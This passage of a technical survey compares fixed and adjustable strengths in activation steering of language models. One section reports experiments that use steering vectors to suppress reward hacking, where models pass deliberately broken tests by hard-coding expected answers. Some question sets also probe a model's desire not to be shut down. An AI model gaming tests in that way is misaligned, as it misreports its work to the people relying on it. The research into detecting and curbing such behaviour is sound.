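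A straight line is sometimes the wrong shape for the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" to compare straight edits with edits along a curved surface fitted to real activations, and the curved edits produced outputs much more like the model's natural ones. If the activations for the seven days form a ring, a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle, where no day lies, and changing the length of the edit would not keep it on the ring. The activations for a tone such as cheerfulness may not curve in this way, so the result does not show that straight edits are harmful in general.

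### A test that would decide between them

To separate the explanations, a researcher could compare inputs that start at different projections, first with the same edit and then with the same end point. The outcome to measure is the loss of coherence compared with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. With many prompts like A and C, the comparisons would be:

| Comparison | A | C | If overshoot causes the damage | If the direction causes it |
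|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same edit | 1 to 7 | 9 to 15 | C loses more | Similar losses |
| Same end point, above the range | 1 to 15 | 9 to 15 | Similar losses | A loses more |
| Same end point, inside the range | 1 to 8 | 9 to 8 | Little loss in either | A loses more |

Anyone who has tested a constant strength can make the first comparison with their existing answers. They can sort the answers by their projection before steering and check whether coherence fell further for those with higher initial projections. Studies of steering usually report averages over prompts, which would hide this difference. It would be best to repeat the comparison at several strengths, because a strength of 1 may cause too little damage to measure and a strength of 5 may make every answer incoherent.

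The researcher could then repeat the third comparison with a cleaner vector or a different route to the same projection. If A's answers improved, the direction must have caused some of the damage. The cleaned vectors in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* would be good candidates. They did well on AxBench, but that experiment did not match the final projections.

A clear answer depends on p measuring the feature well. If v partly represents a topic, two inputs at p = 8 may differ in cheerfulness, and a problem with the direction would look like a problem with the amount. Matching the inputs by how cheerful readers find the steered text would be a useful check.

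Activation capping moved low projections up to a typical value without lowering scores on capability tests. This is only weak evidence for the overshoot explanation, because many of the edits were probably small, and small edits would have done little harm even with a slightly faulty direction. Inputs like A, which need a large edit to reach a normal value, are a better test. If their text stays fluent, setting the amount correctly is enough. Otherwise, changing the strength won't solve the problem, and those inputs need a better direction or a different route.

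## Whether adjusting the amount makes steering reliable across prompts

Steered text can read well and still change in the wrong direction. A vector that makes most answers more cheerful may make others gloomier, and an average over prompts hides those failures. Adjusting the strength helps when the vector has a useful effect on an input but was applied too weakly or too strongly, but it may not help when the vector's effect on that input is harmful.

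### The effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation input by input. They used 40 sets of questions with two possible answers, most of which tested for traits such as openness, narcissism or a desire not to be shut down. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with contrastive activation addition, and for each question they computed

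m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They measured m at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. If the slope is negative, the question is anti-steerable, and adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

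Steerability varied widely between questions in every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. When a behaviour was easy to steer on average, such as willingness to accept a new and neutral goal, most questions clustered around one high value. When it was hard to steer, such as a preference for quick rewards, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst sets and found nearly the same best layers, so a bad choice of layer does not explain these results. The pattern was much the same with other ranges of multipliers.

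The answer format explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so neither letter should have had an advantage. Steering was still stronger for some behaviours when the intended answer was B, and for others when it was A. It was also generally stronger towards "Yes" than towards "No".

Such a bias could make half of the questions anti-steerable. Suppose steering adds 1 to m through the behaviour but also pushes the model towards B by 2. Then m rises by 3 when B is the intended answer and falls by 1 when A is. Doubling the strength changes these figures to +6 and −2, so m still falls for half of the questions. The answer format explained much of the variance in steerability in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

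Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was weaker. The effect tended to shrink more when the instruction had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, though this link was weak. An adjustable strength could help when a new prompt reduces the effect without reversing it. If the effect halves, for example, doubling the strength should roughly restore it.

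### What predicts reliable steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these question sets with a multiplier of 1. They built each vector in seven ways, using training prompts that included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five examples, or any combination of these. All seven methods had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. With every method, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many questions. The share was about a third overall and ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the set.

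Two measurements on the training activations predicted which sets would be reliable. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of answers. If two pairs have differences of (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with either. The other is the discriminability index, which divides the gap between the two groups' mean projections by their spread:

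d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋)).

In the worked example, the gap is 6. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 6 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 6, d′ is 1 and many neutral texts have higher projections than many cheerful ones. Sets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

More training examples would probably not have helped much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same question sets, Braun (2025) found that vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500. Braun concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to match how a model represents a behaviour. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across layers, with steering working best around those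 where the activation differences agreed most.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes instead that measures of separation predict steering success poorly, because vectors made from more examples were shorter but worked better. This may not contradict the result for d′, because a vector's length is a raw distance and, unlike d′, doesn't account for spread.

Both predictors describe a whole set of questions, so a developer can use them to anticipate that a behaviour will be hard to steer, but not to identify the prompts on which steering will backfire. The shares of anti-steerable inputs count a fall in m of 0.01 the same as a fall of 5, and neither necessarily changes the answer. These shares could also be quite different in free text, which has no answer letters.

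### What a change of strength can repair

Treat the behaviour score m as a function of the activation h at the steered layer. Its gradient g lists how fast m rises with each entry of h. For a small edit,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α(g·v),

so the change in behaviour is about α(g·v). The number g·v is how fast the score rises as the activation moves along v, and it differs between inputs because later layers use the same activation direction differently in different contexts.

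If g·v is small and positive, a larger α helps. But when g·v is 0.1, raising m by 3 takes an α of 30, which may ruin the text before m rises that far. If g·v is negative, a small positive α lowers m, and a larger one lowers it further. It is then better to leave the input unsteered, make α negative or use another direction.

When the edits are small, a rule that varies the strength but keeps it positive cannot change which inputs are anti-steerable, because α(g·v) has the same sign as g·v for every positive α. This is true however accurately the rule measures the feature.

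Some invented values of g·v show what can go wrong with a target:

| Input | Projection | g·v | Change in m from adding 6 | Change in m with a target of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 |

A has the lowest projection, so steering to the target pushes it the most and does more harm than the constant. The small fall for C is intended because C started above the target. If C had been the anti-steerable input instead of A, a floor of 6 would not have changed it, but only because its projection happened to be high.

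A push that helps when small can do harm when large, because the response can curve. With the second-order term included, the change in m is about α(g·v) + ½cα², where c measures the curvature. If g·v is 0.5 and c is −0.2, a push of 2.5 raises m by about 0.6, a push of 5 leaves it unchanged, and a push of 6 lowers it by 0.6. Adjusting the strength can fix this case by making the push smaller.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this overshoot is not the main cause. Their multipliers were symmetric around zero, and a bend of this form has the same effect on m at −1.5 as at 1.5, so it adds nothing to the slope. An input that only overshoots would still have a positive slope. The negative slopes therefore suggest that the multiplier has the wrong sign for those inputs, unless the response bends in a more complicated way. Braun and colleagues' measure uses a single positive multiplier,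 so it cannot distinguish overshoot from a wrong sign.

### Which rules can stop or reverse the push

The table applies this to rules for strengthening a feature.

| Rule | Can it leave an input unsteered? | Can it reverse the push? | What determines the strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | No | No | One tuned number |
| Target | Only if the projection is already there | Yes, above the target | The projection |
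| Floor | Yes | No | The projection |
| Gate from 0 to 1 | Yes, or nearly | No | A detector |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Nearly | No | How much steering changes the next word |
| CLAS | Only where its coefficient crosses zero | Yes | Training on good answers |
| PSR | Yes | No | Training on instructed answers |

A rule that can stop steering is useful only if it stops on inputs where steering would backfire. A gate for harmful requests closes when a request looks harmless, which is a different condition. A rule with a target amount reverses the steering when there is already too much of the feature, which is also different from g·v being negative.

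Dynamic Activation Composition comes closer to making steering reliable across prompts because it measures the effect of steering. But it measures only the size of the effect, not its direction, so it steers strongly even when the effect is large and in the wrong direction, and barely steers when the effect is helpful but too small.

The learned rules have the best chance of making steering reliable across prompts. The coefficient that Hsu and colleagues train in CLAS can be negative, and it is trained to make good answers more likely, so it could learn to reverse the steering direction where g·v is negative. CLAS's success with random directions is consistent with this, since steering with a positive coefficient along a random direction should make good answers less likely about as often as more likely. PSR's coefficient cannot be negative, so it can at most learn to turn steering off. Both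 methods still have to identify anti-steerable inputs from the activation, and ten training examples may include few of them.

### Detecting a feature and controlling it

The projection p depends on the activation and the steering direction, while the gradient g depends on what later layers do with the activation. Two inputs can therefore both have a projection of 5 even if g·v is 0.4 for one and −0.4 for the other. Any rule based only on p gives both inputs the same edit.

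Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that adding a direction that detects a concept very well can suppress that concept. They studied the outputs of single attention heads in three models, with five concepts such as truthfulness and seeking wealth. In 97 per cent of cases, an answer that favoured wealth had a higher projection onto one direction in Qwen 2.5 14B than an answer that did not, but adding that direction made the model steadily less inclined to choose wealth. They found three such inverted directions for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They had searched many heads for strong examples, so this does not show how common inversion is.

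To identify these directions without generating text, Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured projections in later heads that also detected the concept. They reversed the steering vector if those projections fell on average. This check correctly classified 82 per cent of 90 normal and inverted directions. They then applied the check to inference-time intervention (ITI), an established method that adds a difference of means at the heads that detect a concept best. Reversing the vectors that the check flagged improved results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent.

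These inverted directions fail on average over inputs, so one change of sign fixes them and the strength can remain constant. An anti-steerable input is different, because the same vector works on most other inputs. But someone could adapt the method to single prompts, because it measures the response to each question before averaging. They would run the model on the prompt with and without a small push, then stop or reverse the steering if the push lowered the later projections. Torop and colleagues did not try this, and the response to a single prompt would probably be a less reliable guide than an average over many.

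Measurements closer to the model's output also help predict success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) converts the steering direction into word scores using the output matrix, which the model applies to its final activations. This resembles calculating g·v while ignoring the layers between the steering point and the output. The scores correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. A related measure of how directly a concept can be decoded with the output matrix reached 0.86 to 0.91 across five. Both tests compared 24 families of concepts, not individual inputs.

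### Choosing a direction for each input

If v has the wrong sign for some inputs, a different fixed direction might still work for all of them. Suppose activations have two dimensions, v is (1, 0), and two inputs have gradients of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Pushing along v helps the first input and harms the second, while pushing along (0, 1) helps both. If the second gradient were (−0.6, −0.8), no single direction could help both.

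Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a few hundred inputs will almost always share some direction that helps them all slightly. Finding one that also works on new inputs is harder, and several researchers think no single direction will work well enough. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), for example, models steerability as dependent on the angle between the steering vector and an axis that differs from sample to sample.

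In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) choose a direction for each input without training a network. At each selected attention head, they sort the activations of truthful answers into two to six clusters, and those of untruthful answers into the same number. They pair each untruthful cluster with a different truthful one, draw an arrow from the untruthful cluster to the truthful one, and keep the pairing whose arrows point in the most similar directions. Six clusters allow 720 possible pairings, few enough to try them all.

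Each arrow is then a possible steering direction. For a new activation, the nearest-cluster version uses the closest cluster's arrow. The min-perp version uses the arrow with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, which is meant to preserve more of the original meaning. The strength is still a tuned constant, scaled by each head's usual spread, so the method adapts the direction to each activation but doesn't solve the problem of how much to steer.

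Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA on TruthfulQA, choosing the settings on one set of questions and scoring on another. Their score, shown in the table out of 100, is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) multiplies every activation by the same matrices, so its edit varies with the activation although the operation is fixed.

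| Model | Unsteered | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

The average gain over the unsteered model was 34 per cent for min-perp, 29 for nearest-cluster, 17 for SEA and 16 for ITI. About half of min-perp's average comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled. Without that model, the averages are about 20 per cent for min-perp, 21 for SEA and 6 for ITI. The comparison between min-perp and ITI is the most useful because both methods used the same range of strengths and numbers of heads. It suggests that choosing among directions helps on average, although ITI did better than min-perp on two models and IDEEA had an extra setting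 to tune, the number of clusters.

Wang and colleagues think that a single average direction can steer a model towards whichever kind of truthful answer it produces most easily, such as "I have no comment". On Llama 2 7B, 37 per cent of the unsteered answers were refusals. ITI reduced this to 31 per cent and min-perp to 8 per cent. Min-perp also did better on some other tasks on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded in turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones 51 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for contrastive activation addition and 37 per cent for ITI. For avoiding toxic answers, however, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder gave 92 per cent safe responses, compared with 85 per cent for the better version of IDEEA.

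When Wang and colleagues selected the nearest truthful and untruthful clusters independently for each activation, scores were lower than with the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 3.3 points on average. IDEEA picks a direction by its resemblance to the activation, which does not guarantee that g·v is positive. Its scores are averages over questions, so they could rise even if steering still backfired on the same share of questions.

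Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, let the direction vary continuously. They train a function f(h) to score how strongly an activation expresses a concept, and steer along its gradient:

v(h) = ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖.

If f matched the behaviour score m exactly, ∇f would equal g and a small push would change m by α‖g‖, which is never negative for a positive α, so no input would be anti-steerable. If f is a linear probe, its gradient is the same everywhere and the method becomes ordinary steering with one direction. Passing the probe's output through a logistic function changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so f needs a non-linearity that makes the direction vary with the input.

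Li and colleagues report that their method controls model behaviour more strongly and reliably than static vectors across several models and tasks. It reached 88.8 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about seeking wealth. But a function that detects a concept may not predict how the model will respond to an edit. The inverted directions that Torop and colleagues found are linear examples of this problem, and a nonlinear detector could have it too.

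Other methods learn more than the amount. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which is for models that read both images and text, trains a small network to predict a steering vector from the last token of the prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns a non-linear edit that depends on the context. *FineSteer*, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, decides whether to steer and uses a vector made for the query. Because these methods can change the direction and the amount together, a better score would not show which change was responsible.

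### Testing the share of anti-steerable inputs

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether an adjustable strength lowers the share of anti-steerable inputs. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to methods that use projections, such as affine concept editing.

A researcher could start with their question sets, recording each question's projection before steering and the change in m after adding a constant. If most anti-steerable questions have high projections, a floor would avoid steering them. If they are equally common at every projection, no rule based on the projection alone can separate them from the rest.

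The researcher could then compare a constant, a target, a floor, a gate and a learned coefficient, using the same vector and layer for each. The results should give the numbers of questions helped, harmed and left alone, along with the average change in m, because the number harmed is misleading by itself. Suppose steering helps 67 questions out of 100 and harms 33. A gate that closes at random on half of the questions would help about 33 and harm about 17, which halves the share of anti-steerable inputs without detecting them. As a control, the researcher could shuffle each rule's strengths among the questions. If the shuffled version does as well, the rule has not matched the strength to the input.

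A researcher could also use the answer key to find the most that changing the sign could achieve, by calculating g·v for each question and pushing in whichever direction raises m. For small edits, no question would then be anti-steerable, even though the vector stays the same. If a learned coefficient came close to that result on new questions, adjusting the amount could make steering much more reliable. If m rose only slightly on many questions even with the answer key, those questions would need a different direction. A second test on free text would need several answers per prompt, because the tone of a single answer can change by chance even without steering.

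## Whether adjustable strength beats a well-tuned fixed strength

Adjusting the strength could be worthwhile even if just as many inputs moved the wrong way, as long as it produced more of the feature on average for the same damage. Many papers report such an advantage. But the adjustable method in those papers often differs from the fixed-strength method in other ways, and any of those differences could account for the advantage.

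### What a fair comparison holds constant

A comparison of fixed and adjustable strength should use the same steering vector, layers, tokens and training examples for both methods. The vector may matter most. In the truthfulness tests of Adaptive Activation Steering, better vectors helped much more than adjusting the strength. Both methods also need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries 40 settings of the adjustable method but copies the fixed strength from an older paper, the adjustable method will probably win even if adjusting the strength does nothing.

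An adjustable strength may produce better writing than a fixed one only because its edits are smaller on average, which is easy to overlook. To remove the feature in the worked example, a cap of 4 changes A, B and C by 0, −1 and −5, or 2 units on average, while the usual constant subtracts 6 from each. If the capped model writes better, the researcher should therefore also try subtracting 2 from each. That leaves C at 7, still inside the range for text with the feature, so the smaller constant might preserve the quality of the writing but fail to remove the feature.

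Comparing one setting of each method rarely shows which is better. Suppose a cap removes 80 per cent of the unwanted behaviour and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while a constant removes 90 per cent and lowers it by 4. A weaker constant that removes 80 per cent might lower accuracy by 1 point or by 3, and only testing it can show which method is better. Testing both methods at many strengths gives two curves of behaviour removed against accuracy lost, which can be compared at any level of removal. Curves also help when methods have different controls. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, every method that adds a vector runs through the same code with the same eleven strengths, but the methods that rotate or interpolate activations have no equivalent setting.

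Another approach is to fix the cost and compare the benefits. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in this way. They measured the cost as

K = average of KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) over neutral sentences,

where P₀ and P₁ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and they compared all directions at the same K. This would flatter a gate, as the Wikipedia tests of DSAS did, because a good gate stays closed on neutral sentences. A fair test also has to measure the damage on inputs that need steering.

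The mix of test inputs can also determine whether adjustable strength does better, because a fixed strength also steers inputs that need no steering. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes steering a model to say that some mathematics problems are unsolvable. Without a gate, the model also gave up on many problems it could have solved. A gate on each token prevented most of these mistakes.

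Sadeghi and Becker had less success with a similar gate. They steered three models towards saying "I don't know", but only on questions that a probe flagged as ones the model probably couldn't answer. To succeed, the gate had to keep at least 80 per cent of the extra "I don't know" answers on questions where the model was wrong and unsure, and at most half of the mistaken ones on questions the model had answered correctly. The gate protected correct answers, but it met both conditions in only one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

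### Caps, floors and addition against reward hacking

Meek and colleagues compared caps, floors and constants as ways to stop Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Their comparison is one of the most direct, and it helps fill a gap in the Assistant Axis experiment, which gave no capability results for a tuned constant.

They used programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contain deliberate errors, so a model can pass them only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated. The honest-submission rate is the share in which it submitted a faithful solution, so a run with no submission doesn't count. To check whether steering made the model less capable, they also gave it the original tasks with correct tests and recorded how many it solved.

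They steered at layer 35, on every token of the model's reasoning, using three types of vector:

- The hacking direction is a difference of means between reasoning that heads towards a hack and reasoning that rejects one. They capped it or subtracted a constant.
- The rules direction separates reasoning that cites a written set of rules against hacking from other reasoning. They applied a floor or added a constant.
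- The optimised vectors come from gradient descent, which made honest statements more probable and hacking statements less probable. They trained one vector for the cap and another for addition, so these two methods do not share a direction.

Capping the projection onto the hacking direction made sense here because, in the reasoning just before a tool call, the highest projection predicted a hack better than the average projection did.

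The test used 30 tasks with two random seeds, giving 60 runs for each rate. The table gives percentages, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 (18–37) | 60 (49–70) | 75 (65–83) |
| Rules in the prompt | 2 (0–7) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10 (5–18) | 67 (56–76) | 75 (65–83) |
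| Hacking direction, cap at −4 | 5 (2–12) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3 (1–10) | 72 (61–80) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −12 | 0 (0–4) | 75 (65–83) | 72 (61–80) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0 (0–4) | 85 (76–91) | 73 (63–82) |
| Hacking direction, add −2 | 3 (1–10) | 80 (70–87) | 72 (61–80) |
| Hacking direction, add −4 | 2 (0–7) | 88 (80–94) | 70 (60–79) |
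| Hacking direction, add −6 | 0 (0–4) | 78 (68–86) | 77 (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, add −8 | 0 (0–4) | 77 (67–84) | 70 (60–79) |
| Optimised, cap at −4 | 3 (1–10) | 83 (74–90) | 70 (60–79) |
| Optimised, cap at −8 | 2 (0–7) | 75 (65–83) | 63 (53–73) |
| Optimised, cap at −12 | 0 (0–4) | 75 (65–83) | 65 (54–74) |
| Optimised, add 12 | 0 (0–4) | 88 (80–94) | 77 (67–84) |
| Optimised, add 16 | 0 (0–4) | 92 (84–96) | 82 (72–88) |
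| Optimised, add 20 | 0 (0–4) | 95 (88–98) | 72 (61–80) |
| Rules direction, floor at 5 | 22 (14–32) | 50 (40–60) | 82 (72–88) |
| Rules direction, floor at 10 | 20 (13–30) | 62 (51–71) | 78 (68–86) |
| Rules direction, floor at 16.5 | 10 (5–18) | 58 (48–68) | 73 (63–82) |
| Rules direction, add 8 | 3 (1–10) | 80 (70–87) | 72 (61–80) |
| Rules direction, add 16 | 3 (1–10) | 83 (74–90) | 68 (58–77) |

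Along the hacking direction, the cap and the constant did about equally well. The cap at −8 and the constant of −2 both reduced hacking to 3 per cent, but the capped model solved more of the original tasks (77 per cent against 72). At the settings that first eliminated hacking, −12 for the cap and −6 for the constant, the task figures were reversed. Meek and colleagues say that addition has similar effects and is the simplest method.

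Along the rules direction, addition produced at least 80 per cent honest submissions, compared with at most 62 per cent for the floor. The floors tested may have been too low, since hacking was still falling at the highest one.

Addition also did better than capping with the optimised vectors, but this may be due to how the vectors were trained. A cap doesn't change tokens below its limit, so those tokens contribute no gradient. The two vectors were also trained with different learning rates.

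Putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as any steering method, but most of that benefit disappeared when the user told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests.

### The size of the edits

Meek and colleagues expected caps to disturb the model less than addition does, and measured the size of each edit as

|c| · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where c is the change in projection and Σ is the covariance of the model's ordinary reasoning activations. The square root makes a step count for more in a direction where activations vary little. They averaged this over all tokens, counting zero for any token that a cap left alone, and conclude that their caps and floors perturb activations less than uniform addition.

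Which method makes smaller edits depends on the settings. Along the hacking direction, the square root is the same for both methods, so their edit sizes differ only in the average of |c|. Adding −4 moves every token by 4. A cap at −16 moves a token at 0 by 16 and leaves a token at −20 unchanged. The cap's average edit can be below 4 only if the mean projection is below −12. Very different edits can also have the same average, such as moving one token in ten by 20 and moving every token by 2. The measurements of edit size come from only five runs per setting.

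### Results outside programming

Meek and colleagues then tried the vectors on 400 tasks in ordinary language from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks with scoring rules that a model can exploit. They used 91 prompts to choose strengths and 309 for the test. For some settings, they retrained the optimised vectors to favour refusing to cheat, with no mention of submitting code. A language model judged whether each answer was a hack or degenerate (broken). The table again gives percentages with 90 per cent intervals.

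| Setting | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42 (38–47) | 54 (50–59) | 4 (2–6) |
| Hacking direction, add −24 | 28 (24–32) | 72 (67–76) | 1 (0–2) |
| Rules direction, floor at 40 | 30 (26–35) | 63 (58–67) | 7 (5–10) |
| Rules direction, add 24 | 27 (23–31) | 71 (66–75) | 3 (2–5) |
| Rules direction, add 32 | 29 (25–33) | 62 (58–67) | 9 (6–12) |
| Optimised, cap at −3 | 34 (29–38) | 63 (59–68) | 3 (2–5) |
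| Optimised, add 20 | 23 (19–27) | 67 (62–71) | 11 (8–14) |
| Retrained, cap at −15 | 23 (19–27) | 74 (70–78) | 3 (2–5) |
| Retrained, cap at −25 | 18 (15–22) | 74 (70–78) | 8 (6–11) |
| Retrained, add 24 | 12 (10–16) | 82 (78–85) | 6 (4–8) |
| Retrained, add 28 | 6 (4–8) | 83 (80–87) | 11 (8–14) |

Adding 28 along the retrained vector reduced hacking the most but nearly tripled the share of degenerate answers. Adding 24 did better than the cap at −25 in all three columns, though again the two vectors came from separate training. Along the rules direction, adding 24 did somewhat better than the floor. The test included no cap on the hacking direction, so it doesn't compare caps and constants along the same vector. But a large constant need not break the text, since subtracting 24 along the hacking direction, three times the largest amount used for programming, left only 1 per cent of answers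 degenerate.

### How far 60 runs can separate the methods

Steering clearly reduced hacking in the programming runs. Without steering, 16 of the 60 runs contained a hack, while most of the steered settings had three or fewer runs with one. The results are too close to rank the best settings, because hack rates of 0 and 2 per cent differ by a single run.

The solve rates are even harder to compare. The cap at −16 solved 44 of 60 tasks, the constant of −4 solved 42, and the optimised vector with a strength of 16 solved 49. If two methods both have a true rate of 75 per cent and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

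√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.08,

so a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. To detect a true difference of 5 points reliably, Meek and colleagues would need about 1,200 runs per method. Their runs took about three hours each on one high-end graphics processor.

The optimised vector's peak solve rate of 82 per cent, at a strength of 16, is probably luck, although it is higher than the 75 per cent without steering. It was one of the two highest rates among 20 steered settings, which averaged 73 per cent. If all 20 had a true rate of 73 per cent, the highest score would still be expected to be in the low 80s. The same vector scored 77 per cent at a strength of 12 and 72 per cent at 20.

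Pooling the settings makes the comparison more precise. When steered along the hacking direction, the model solved the task in 224 of 300 runs with the five caps (75 per cent) and in 173 of 240 with the four constants (72 per cent). The true difference could plausibly range from 5 points in favour of the constant to 10 in favour of the cap, so a very large advantage for either method is unlikely, at least on these tasks. The difference on other tasks is less certain, because the runs covered only 30 different tasks, including ten on which the model had hacked before.

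### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues tested many more methods but did not isolate the effect of adjustable strength. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures: one for how clearly the output expresses the concept, eleven for side effects, one for transfer to other languages and two for dependence on the training data. They applied 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested nearly all the methods on 500 concepts.

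The side-effect score is the average loss across the eleven measures, with each loss divided by that measure's range. A score of 0.12 therefore means an average loss of 12 per cent of the range. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a generated prompt without also having larger side effects. This held for over 99.8 per cent of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and for 89 and 92 per cent when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

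Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did. The best-known example is the all-layer version of PSR, which learns its coefficient by imitating a prompt. At its chosen strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12.

Of the methods, only the two versions of PSR and AUSteer, from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, adjust their strength to the activation. The table compares PSR with prompting and with three constant vectors at layer 20. SSV is trained to make example answers more probable, RePS is trained on preferences between answers, and the third vector is a difference of means. The figures are gains over the unsteered model in the overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency and has a maximum of 2. They come from 50 of the concepts, with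 prompts in English and translations into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| SSV, constant | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| RePS, constant | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
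| Difference of means, constant | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In English on the smaller model, single-layer PSR did slightly worse than SSV. It expressed the concept a little more but lost more relevance and fluency. This is the closest SteerScope comes to comparing a learned coefficient with a learned constant at the same layer, and it shows no benefit from adjusting the strength. Differences in training confound the comparison, because PSR made 15 passes through its training data and SSV made 3, and PSR also learned from generated prompts.

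On the larger model, PSR scored far higher than SSV, but SSV had probably trained badly, since it reused the smaller model's settings and did worse than a difference of means, which needs no such training. RePS, which also uses a fixed strength, scored almost twice as high as single-layer PSR on the smaller model and nearly matched it on the larger one. The training objective can therefore matter more than whether the strength varies.

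All-layer PSR did best, but unlike the constants in the table, it edits every layer as well as varying its strength. SteerScope has no constant that edits every layer, but Heyman and Vandeputte tested one. It came within 0.1 points of PSR on AxBench, so most of PSR's lead probably comes from editing and training all the layers together.

AUSteer did not increase concept expression on either model at its chosen strength. This is unsurprising because AUSteer multiplies the existing activation, while the task in SteerScope is to bring an unrelated concept into an answer.

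The strongest hint in favour of adjustable strength comes from the other languages. Most methods still expressed the concept there, but with larger side effects. On the smaller model, the loss of relevance was larger than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and the loss of fluency for 9 of 13. Single-layer PSR was an exception for both. Its fluency loss was 0.38 points in English and 0.34 in the other languages, while the loss rose from 0.35 to 0.52 for SSV and from 0.26 to 0.58 for the difference of means. This may be because a coefficient computed from the activation adapts when the activations change with the language. It may instead be because both versions of PSR learn to imitate a prompt, and prompting itself transferred almost perfectly.

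### Why the findings seem to conflict

Hsu and colleagues found that CLAS beat a constant strength in every comparison of averages they made. But in Zhu and Zhu's tests, no adjustable rule consistently beat brief steering at a constant strength on both control and capability. These findings are compatible because the experiments differed in almost everything else.

Hsu and colleagues trained CLAS for each task, while Zhu and Zhu left the adjustable rules at their published settings. CLAS gained most where an answer has to change partway through, whereas brief steering works well when the opening words determine the rest, as in a refusal. Hsu and colleagues applied their fixed strength to every layer, but Zhu and Zhu applied theirs to a single layer for as little as one token. The CLAS comparison scored only the intended behaviour. Zhu and Zhu also required methods to preserve capability.

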